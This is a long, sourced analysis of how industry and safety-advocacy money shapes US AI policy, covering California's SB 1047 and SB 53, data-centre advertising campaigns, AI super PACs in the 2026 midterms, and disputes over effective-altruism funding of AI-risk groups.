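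### What paid speakers must disclose

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides require an influencer paid to recommend a face cream to disclose the payment clearly if it could affect how much weight people give to the recommendation. But the guides rest on a law against deception in commerce, and a video in favour of a national AI policy does not sell anything. Federal election law requires a sponsor's name on many paid advertisements about candidates, but a video about China and AI can avoid those rules by not mentioning a candidate.

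The law is much stricter about foreign money than about domestic money. Columbia Journalism Review describes the 2024 indictment of two Russians accused of secretly financing a company that paid well-known American commentators roughly $100,000 a week. Prosecutors relied partly on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who work for foreign interests to disclose that work. The act could apply if Beijing secretly paid an American creator to praise Chinese AI, whereas an American nonprofit can pay for praise of American AI without telling viewers.

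### The fight over SB 1047

Hidden sponsorship does less harm when listeners can check the claim for themselves. In 2024, people could check many of the claims about California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced that February. In its final form, the bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train, as well as models adapted from these at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

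Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, warned in a June letter that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. This was a serious exaggeration. The bill then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. The claim became false in August, when legislators removed the perjury clause and left only civil penalties.

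Others feared the end of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development because nobody would build on software that its maker might switch off. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, had invested in Li's start-up. The final text applied the shutdown requirement only to copies that developers controlled, so a downloaded model would have kept working. It also exempted almost every open model of the time because they had cost less than $100 million.

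But the worry was reasonable for the very largest models. A company that released one would have remained responsible for copies that others modified cheaply, and nobody had a reliable way to stop users from removing the safeguards, so its lawyers might well have advised against the release.

The claim that the bill would help China is a forecast, so the bill's text cannot prove or disprove it. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that national security was a reason to leave such rules to the federal government. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. If so, moving to Texas would not exempt a company. A Chinese company that stayed out of the Californian market could ignore the bill, but opponents did not show how much a safety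 plan and a yearly audit would slow its American competitors.

Supporters also made simplified claims. Wiener often said that the bill only asked companies to do what they had already promised. The leading companies had promised governments that they would do safety testing, but they had not agreed to compulsory audits or to lawsuits by the state's attorney general. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. California inspected sandwich shops and had no comparable inspection for AI models, but the comparison left out negligence law, under which people injured by an AI system could already sue.

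The bill's supporters were mostly open about who they were. The Center for AI Safety's political arm, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, officially sponsored the bill. But the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and might have gained customers from the bill. After critics pointed this out, Hendrycks said he would give up his stake.

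The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the bill went too far, though he may have had other reasons for the veto.

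Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that opponents had fought hardest, which were the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the duty of reasonable care.

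### American Edge and the data-centre advertisements

While California was debating SB 1047, the American Edge Project ran Facebook advertisements against AI regulation in general. It spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 of them between February and June 2024, and 6 to 7.5 million people saw them, according to data from Meta's advertising library reported in Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. One advertisement called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Others asked people to write to their representatives against "misguided legislation" without naming a bill, so readers could not check what they were opposing. The template letter warned that China was extending its lead in AI patent filings, but patent counts are a poor guide to who has the best AI.

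American Edge received $38 million from Meta in its 2019 and 2020 fiscal years and another $47.5 million in 2021–22 from a source it did not have to name. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, responded to Transformer with the same message as the advertisements, that losing America's technological edge to China would endanger national security and the economy. Meta did not respond. The group's first advertisement, in August 2020, did not mention policy. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes it as an uplifting film about how technology had kept the country connected during the pandemic. Build American AI's campaign also started with something pleasant and turned to politics later.

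*Data centers have a political problem* (Miller, 2025) reports that by late 2025 candidates had won elections by campaigning against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, and that technology companies began paying for advertisements in response. These disputes are mostly about electricity bills, water and jobs, and rarely about catastrophe. But building larger AI systems requires data centres, so a town that refuses one also slows AI development a little.

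Meta's television advertisement about Altoona, Iowa, shows a diner, a farm and a water tower while a resident says that work had started to slow down before Meta arrived. Grist checked the advertisement and found that Altoona is a suburb of 19,000 people about 15 minutes from Des Moines. Meta says its data centre there supports more than 400 operational jobs, while the local casino employs nearly 1,000 people. Meta spent at least $5 million airing the advertisement in places including Sacramento and Washington, where it would reach legislators.

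The promise of jobs is true but easy to misread. Meta says its data centre in El Paso, Texas, will cost more than $10 billion and support more than 300 permanent jobs on the site, or roughly $33 million per job (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion*, 2026). Greg LeRoy of the research group Good Jobs First told Grist that developers have collected well over $1 million in state subsidies for each permanent job. Critics also use a misleading number. Food & Water Watch calculated that a permanent data-centre job in Virginia takes nearly 100 times as much investment as a comparable job elsewhere. Most of that investment is the companies' own spending on buildings and machines, so the ratio does not show that a community loses from the deal.

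Tax revenue is a better argument for the companies, since it can pay for schools and fire services in places with few other sources of revenue. Construction also brings customers to local businesses, although Fortune (2026) found that rising housing costs near Meta's site in rural Louisiana were pushing some residents out.

Claims about electricity costs are harder to judge. A Virginia advertisement said that data centres pay their own energy costs. State regulators have approved new rates to protect households from the cost of serving data centres, but these only take effect in 2027. An Indiana law was supposed to make data centres pay most of their costs, but the first filing under it still leaves other customers paying nearly 40%, according to a consumer advocate quoted by Fortune (2025).

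Virginia Connects, which sounds like a residents' association, sponsored the Virginia advertisement. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, set it up in 2024, then set up Texas Connects, Connected Ohio, Oregon Connects and others. *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (Baumhardt, 2026) shows how similar the groups' videos look, and Jackson and Totoni found one Google advertising account behind several of their websites. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that the groups' advertisements in five states have had nearly 54 million views on YouTube. The coalition's president, Josh Levi, says that the groups represent many parts of the industry and educate communities about its benefits. He has not hidden the coalition's connection to the groups from reporters, but viewers see only the state group's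 name.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has written a newspaper article for real local people to sign. The article, in its *Data Center Federation Toolkit* (2026), has blanks for the signer's name, job and years of service to the community, followed by an assurance that the signer takes residents' concerns seriously. The people who sign it may agree with it, but an editor who receives it from ten towns is still receiving a single opinion, written by the Chamber. The Chamber does concede in its advice to coalition members, *Data Center Advocacy* (2026), that the industry "has not always gotten it right".

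New Mexico is testing whether the law covers such campaigns. In April 2026 the state's ethics commission sued to make a group called Elevate New Mexico register as a lobbyist. The group had promoted a data centre planned by OpenAI and Oracle with leaflets showing a smiling young woman, who was a stock-photo model. Its postal address was in Virginia, and the public affairs firm APCO Worldwide had paid for some of its digital advertisements. Jackson and Totoni report that in 1993 APCO helped the tobacco company Philip Morris create a group to discredit research on second-hand smoke. APCO did not respond to them.

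Build American AI joined the push for data centres at the end of August 2026, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin with about $50 million in the bank. It says data centres must benefit communities first, and it praises the governor of Texas for making companies pay for what they use (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). It also warned against letting "the loudest and most extreme voices" decide. That is a wrong description of the opponents, because they are the majority. In an August survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points since March (Wilkins, *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, 2026).

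All this is still a small part of American political advertising. By August 2026, AdImpact, which tracks advertisements, had counted $7.6 million of broadcast spending on ads about data centres, or 0.25% of the spending on political issues in its library.

### Paid warnings

Groups that warn about AI also pay for publicity. ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, paid for a 2025 video about losing control of AI on the popular science channel SciShow. The channel told viewers about the partnership, which was better disclosure than the creators in Build American AI's campaign gave.

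Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and opposes Leading the Future, says it is fighting "Big Tech". Its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which was worth $380 billion when Transformer pointed out the contradiction. Anthropic's gift is public, but a voter who sees only the slogan would not guess that a frontier AI company is funding the group. Its co-leader, Brad Carson, may be right to dismiss Build American AI's list of supporters as "vaporware", but the two groups are rivals.

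## Election spending as pressure on legislators

Build American AI and Public First Action both belong to networks that spend money on elections as well as on policy advertisements. A policy advertisement can only try to persuade, but spending against a candidate is political pressure as well as propaganda, because it may end the candidate's career and other politicians notice.

### The Fairshake method

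The AI networks borrowed their method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), the cryptocurrency industry built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

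Fairshake's most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost his seat that year. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) quotes the group's announcement that "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Nobody can show that the money beat Brown, a Democrat in a state that Trump won comfortably. But to pressure other senators, the group only needs them to believe that it did. Brian Armstrong of the crypto company Coinbase said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

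An election fund can deter many more legislators than it can afford to campaign against. Suppose it holds $100 million and a serious campaign against one legislator costs $10 million. If ten legislators publicly support a strict bill, each can expect to be targeted, but if 200 do, each has only a 5% chance. The threat is therefore strongest when the bill has few public supporters, and legislators who would be willing to join a large group may refuse to go first.

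Fairshake also gave small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. These donations rewarded its allies and let it claim a 91% success rate in 2024, which made it look more powerful than it was.

Leading the Future started in August 2025, emboldened by Fairshake's success, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. It said that its fund was $100 million and that it would oppose politicians who held the industry back, Fortune (2025) reported.

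### Two networks

Koltai (2026) traced the money on both sides in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for Bellingcat. The super PAC Leading the Future has received $125 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. Of the roughly $52 million it had paid out by the start of November 2026, $20 million went to Think Big, a super PAC that addresses Democratic voters, and $20 million went to American Mission, a super PAC that addresses Republicans.

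The nonprofit Public First Action has given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to a third committee, Public First PAC. It said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The two networks disagree less than their ads suggest. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to a CNBC article reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But Public First Action defends the states' right to set their own AI rules, while Leading the Future wants a national standard to override those rules.

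Public First Action campaigns for transparency from AI companies but is less open about its own donors than its rival, Leading the Future. Much of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money came from Public First Action, which can keep its donors secret because it is a nonprofit. Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's findings, the group sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

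Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". But the company did not mention this restriction in February, and many journalists assumed the money was for elections, as in Bloomberg Government's February article *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The restriction became public only in April, after Transformer asked the company whether the gift was legal, since government contractors may not make political contributions.

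Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* argues that confusion about how the donations could be used probably helped Public First Action, because politicians thought it could match Leading the Future. If so, the group gained influence from money it could not spend on elections.

The restriction also limits the group less than it seems to. Tax rules forbid this kind of nonprofit from making elections its primary activity, which usually means it must spend less than half its money on them. Every dollar Public First Action spends on education therefore lets it spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections, so Anthropic's $40 million could allow nearly $40 million in election spending. The education can also look like campaigning. One of the group's advertisements told voters that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked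 them to call him about AI safeguards. Separately, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC, which can spend it on candidates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

Meta has concentrated its election spending on the states, where legislators introduced nearly 1,100 AI bills in 2025, by a count that Future Caucus quotes. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, explains that Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California and, with Google, supports another that works on California's legislative races. (Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR.) The Texas Tribune reports that Meta's Texas committee spent more than $1.2 million on primaries for state offices, including legislative seats. Meta owns data centres in Texas, and the legislature will consider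 the rules for them in 2027.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai's team at Bellingcat looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the AI networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission used money from the same donors to promote the Republican Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on which voters they were targeting.

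Gober's television advertisement came closest to mentioning AI in a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". The Texas Tribune reports that American Mission accounted for nearly half of the advertising on Gober's behalf in the primary, which Gober won. A Republican who wanted strict AI rules could have voted for Gober without knowing that a group opposed to such rules had paid for the advertisement.

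This makes sense if the advertisements are meant to win seats and the message about AI is meant for politicians, who know who is paying. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, told the Tribune that legislators will probably listen to an industry that spends this much and "may be afraid of making them angry". Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the PACs are mainly electing people who already agree with them. If Roberts is right, the money changes who sits in Congress but not what members dare to say. Gober's race fits his explanation, but the campaign against Alex Bores in New York does not.

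### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former engineer at the data company Palantir, co-wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and barred them from releasing models that risked mass casualties or billion-dollar damage (Tech Brew, 2025). In October 2025, Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a Manhattan seat so safe for Democrats that the primary winner was likely to go to Congress.

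Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November. In a statement carried by Newsio (2025), its leaders said the RAISE Act was the kind of state law that would slow American progress and help China win. This time the group addressed AI directly, and one early advertisement warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Bores told Semafor that it sounded as if his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman" (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

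By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives a slightly higher estimate, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million to support him. The crypto investor Chris Larsen's super PAC spent another $3.3 million for Bores. Because Bores had far more AI money behind him than against him, the race is a poor test of what happens to a candidate the industry attacks.

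Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Leading the Future had spent over $8 million, but Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the law it was campaigning against, and supports a moratorium on building data centres. On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

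Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thinks the attack helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. However, Leading the Future announced its attack only about a month after Bores entered the race, when many newcomers would have been polling badly. The $15 million from Public First probably helped too. One race can't show how much each contributed.

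### The results of November 2026

The AI networks spent much less on the general election. Five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to WIRED figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which wants tighter limits on political money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. But Fairshake had also favoured safe seats when its industry was doing well, so fear of the public is not the only possible explanation.

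The table shows seven contested races in which one or both networks had spent money, some of it in the primaries. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | none listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
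| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | none listed | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | none listed | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | none listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Colorado, 8th district | none listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
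| Alabama, 2nd district | none listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |

Public First lost two of its four races in the table, including the only one where the networks opposed each other, though it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Party explains the results better than AI policy does. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and five of the six Republicans the networks supported in these races lost.

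The clearest sign that AI money can hurt the candidate who receives it comes from South Carolina, where Andrews won after making an issue of Graham's AI money and calling Graham "Data Center Darline". Andrews might have won without the nickname, though. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, but disputes over data centres are rarely about catastrophic risk from AI.

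The crypto industry's election spending, the original model for this approach, also did badly. The industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White, who tracks this spending and is a critic of both industries, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting losing candidates. White concludes that members of Congress now have less reason to fear such spending.

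Election spending probably puts more pressure on legislators in primaries than in general elections. A member of Congress with a safe seat has little to fear from the other party, so a well-funded primary opponent may be the only serious threat. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it supported winners. American Mission also helped three candidates win crowded Republican primaries in Texas.

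OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Did legislators back down?

Several states have weakened AI bills since the super PACs appeared. The RAISE Act is the most suggestive case. In December 2025, within a month of Leading the Future's attack on Bores, Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the bill, reportedly along the lines of a California law that the big developers preferred. Fox News reported that Bores blamed pressure from the technology companies. The timing is consistent with pressure from the super PAC, and Hochul faced her own election in 2026. But venture capital firms and industry groups were also lobbying against the bill, and Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws, so any one of these pressures could have been enough to prompt the rewrite.

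Companies can weaken a bill without an election threat of this kind, as California's SB 53 shows. After industry lobbyists complained that early drafts went too far, late amendments in 2025 cut the bill's fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections and removed outside audits, San Francisco Public Press reports. Leading the Future was only weeks old at the time. Westword (2026) reports that leading Democrats in Colorado moved in May 2026 to replace the state's law on biased AI decisions with a weaker compromise, which a task force appointed by the governor had negotiated in private. There is no evidence that election money played a part.

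States passed more AI rules in 2026 than Trump wanted, but their bills were narrower than before. The Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) explains that governors had vetoed or otherwise blocked broader ones. Legislators may have narrowed their bills because they feared the super PACs, or because they had learned which bills a governor would sign. Before the election, Congress did not pass the national standard that Leading the Future wants.

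Some politicians were not deterred. Shortly after Bores lost, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed public ownership of AI companies and much tougher safety rules than those in the RAISE Act. Asked about the super PACs, he told The New Republic, "I'm just not afraid of them." He won in November. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the super PACs' spending during the campaign, and won a seat in the state senate.

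The cases of El-Sayed and Fiefia show that the threat can fail, but not that it usually does. Politicians who resist make speeches about it, while those who give in say nothing, and the bills they were afraid to write leave no record. A better test would compare legislators who were seeking re-election with retiring colleagues, who had nothing to fear. If only those seeking re-election sponsored fewer AI bills after the attack on Bores, that would be good evidence of deterrence.

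The evidence that the spending drew attention to AI is stronger, though most of it comes from people who wanted that result. Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Public First Action said that it had raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of Bores's defeat, and credited anger at the attacks. Anthropic has said that it donates to raise the profile of the debate. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites, even though its importance to voters had risen more than any other issue's. The fights over data centres and jobs would have drawn attention to AI without any super PAC.

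The money may have made AI a bigger issue while also making legislators more careful. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to lead a push for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First Action was promising to support those who did. The promise of support also puts pressure on politicians. A candidate who starts to warn about AI after watching Public First spend $15 million on Bores may be sincere, but the warning is weaker evidence of danger than it would have been without the money.

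Bores and Lasher both supported the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future targeted only Bores, the act's best-known author. A cautious legislator could conclude that writing AI rules carries a political risk that voting for them does not.

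## Attacks on the funders and groups behind AI warnings

A super PAC can punish politicians for supporting AI rules. Opponents of those rules also attack the researchers and campaigners who warn about AI, making public claims about their character and funding.

David Sacks has both argued against the warnings and attacked the people behind them. In August 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong." According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his reason was that five large American companies were competing hard, so no single model looked likely to dominate. Readers could check this, and Sacks admitted that it might change. Three months later, he argued that rich donors had paid to frighten the public.

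A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in disaster, but people use the word loosely. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe and wants companies to report accidents may get the same label as a campaigner who expects extinction and wants a ban. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, for the kind of pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. It adds that status affects how many people choose to make AI more capable instead of safer. If so, the label can keep good recruits out of safety research without convincing anyone that the risk is small. Campaigners for caution use loose labels too, such as "Big Tech" in Public First Action's attacks.

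### When a speaker's funding matters

A speaker's funding matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word, as they do when a researcher calls unpublished results alarming, but it does not make a claim false.

A speaker's background matters most when the speaker's own story is part of the argument. Jacob Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was viewed more than 100 million times, and many people took it to mean that an engineer had become afraid because of his work. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had feared AI before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic and had the support of a network experienced with the media.

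If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence than it seemed, because Coxon may not have changed his mind over anything he saw inside the companies. But we can't learn from Coxon's biography whether the companies can control what they build. Goertzel also accepted that Coxon's fear seemed sincere. According to the account Goertzel was answering, Coxon left two months before his shares in the company vested, which would have cost him money and suggests he believed his own warning.

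### Did donors buy American opinion?

In November 2025, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires from effective altruism, as Roytburg reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It began with charities for the world's poor, and many of its members now work on catastrophic risk from AI.

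He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has tracked the funding of AI-risk groups for years. In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's "AI panic", she estimated that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on the field since 2014. By late 2025 her total was over $1 billion, much of it from a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. She argued that the hundreds of groups they funded were not a grassroots movement but "a top down one".

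Weiss-Blatt counted money spent to study or reduce AI risk, including money for technical research that most people never hear about. Sacks called the spending "propaganda money" and said it had changed the American debate. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

These figures match a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, published in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In Canada 40% agreed, and in the Netherlands 36%, although donors had spent far less on AI warnings there. Agreement was high in Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%) as well as China. American opinion was therefore ordinary for a rich Western country. Sacks himself said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that in Western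 countries "the AI optimism is a lot lower" (Fortune, 2026).

American warnings could have reached Canadians too, so earlier answers are also useful. In Ipsos's 2022 survey, published before ChatGPT came out, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed with the same statement. The gap was 43 percentage points then and 44 in 2024. American optimism rose by four points over that period, as warnings about AI became front-page news.

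Optimism rose faster elsewhere, by eight points in Canada and Britain and ten in Germany and France. This is the best evidence for Sacks, since something may have held Americans back. But even if donors caused the whole shortfall, they would account for only four to six points of the 44. Britain also fits his argument poorly, because effective altruism began there and funds British AI groups, yet optimism rose as much there as in Canada.

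Other factors could also explain the gap with China. Chinese living standards have risen quickly alongside new technology, while many Americans associate technology companies with lost privacy and lost jobs. China's government restricts public criticism. Ipsos questions people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The survey cannot show how much each factor contributes.

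Americans' worries also fit the theory badly. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears (cheating, bias and job loss) "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". If donors had bought American opinion, Americans would have worried mainly about the dangers the donors were warning of.

### Andrew Ng's complaint about message testing

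Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded an AI education company and a fund that backs AI start-ups, makes a narrower complaint. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely believe that AI may cause extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them.

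Ng cited a large study in which a British group tested alarming messages about AI. Warnings of extinction largely failed. People responded more to warnings about AI in warfare and damage to the environment, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved them to act. Ng therefore expected many messages on these subjects. The study also counts against Sacks, because it suggests that the donors' main warning had not persuaded many people.

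Campaigners of all kinds test messages. A health charity that finds smokers care more about their children than about their own lungs can honestly put the children on its posters. The practice becomes misleading when a group campaigns on something it does not care about. If a group that fears extinction talks only about data centres' use of water, its supporters may win a rule that saves water and does nothing about extinction, and they will have misunderstood what the group wants. Ng suggests checking whether a group's position stays consistent or changes with whatever sways the public. The test is sensible, but he does not name a group that fails it. It also applies to companies, and one that describes AI as a tool for busy parents to one audience and a weapon against China to another would fail it.

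Ng compares fear of AI with fear of nuclear power. He says oil companies encouraged the fear of nuclear power for years, and that air pollution from other fuels killed millions as a result. The comparison shows how much harm exaggerated fear could do, but not that fear of AI is exaggerated, which is what he and the people he criticises disagree about.

### Where the money goes

The largest funder is Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the foundation committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and bringing people into the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August. Most of this growth came after the 2024 survey, so it cannot explain the American result.

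The table shows three of Coefficient Giving's recent grants and three older ones to groups that work on policy. The figures for the recent grants come from Coefficient Giving. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) announced its grant when it opened in 2019, and Politico reported the other two older grants in 2023.

| Recipient | Work | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Research on making AI systems do what people intend | $160 million |
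| Redwood Research | Research on controlling AI systems | More than $70 million over two years |
| Epoch AI | Data on the progress of AI | $68 million over three years |
| CSET, Georgetown University | Research on technology and national security | $55 million |
| RAND | Policy research on AI and biosecurity | More than $15 million |
| Horizon fellowships | AI specialists for Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | Nearly $3 million for the first group |

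Critics sometimes give much larger totals. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a Bull Moose Project report that put the network's spending at $5.9 billion. That is almost four times the total Coefficient Giving reports for AI safety for 2024 through 2026. The network has other donors and a longer history, but Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so the larger figure probably includes money unrelated to AI.

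The grants closest to Sacks's description pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center pays reporters' salaries for up to two years while they cover AI in established newsrooms. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article, lists NBC News, Bloomberg, The Guardian and the Los Angeles Times among the hosts. Coefficient Giving funds Tarbell and Transformer, which discloses this but not the amounts. Readers of a host outlet can take the funding into account only if the outlet mentions it.

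The foundation may have more influence on officials than on the public. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on its AI grants, wrote as lukeprog that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years" rather than from "splashy public communications". This counts against the claim that the money bought public opinion, but it supports the complaint that a private foundation shapes policy where few voters can see it. Muehlhauser's examples of progress include the export controls on chips, which are hard to reconcile with the accusation that the network wants America to lose.

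When Sacks made his accusation, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had "drastically improved human well-being", that AI also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that the foundation supported nonpartisan work on managing them. Adelstein replied that some wealthy people agreeing "isn't an argument against" taking the risk seriously. That is true, but a field that relies on so few funders may still develop narrow views.

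A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after their first conversation. This speed makes sense if very powerful AI is only a few years away, but it leaves a few people to decide which ideas receive support. A researcher who thinks that catastrophe is very unlikely, or that the foundation's favourite research is useless, may have trouble finding another funder of that size. Grantees who can guess what will get their grants renewed may say it without being told to. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a related criticism from the left, that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

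Grantees do disagree in public. Transformer, for example, criticised RAND and CSET in its article on the race with China. It is harder to find out how freely grantees would criticise the foundation itself.

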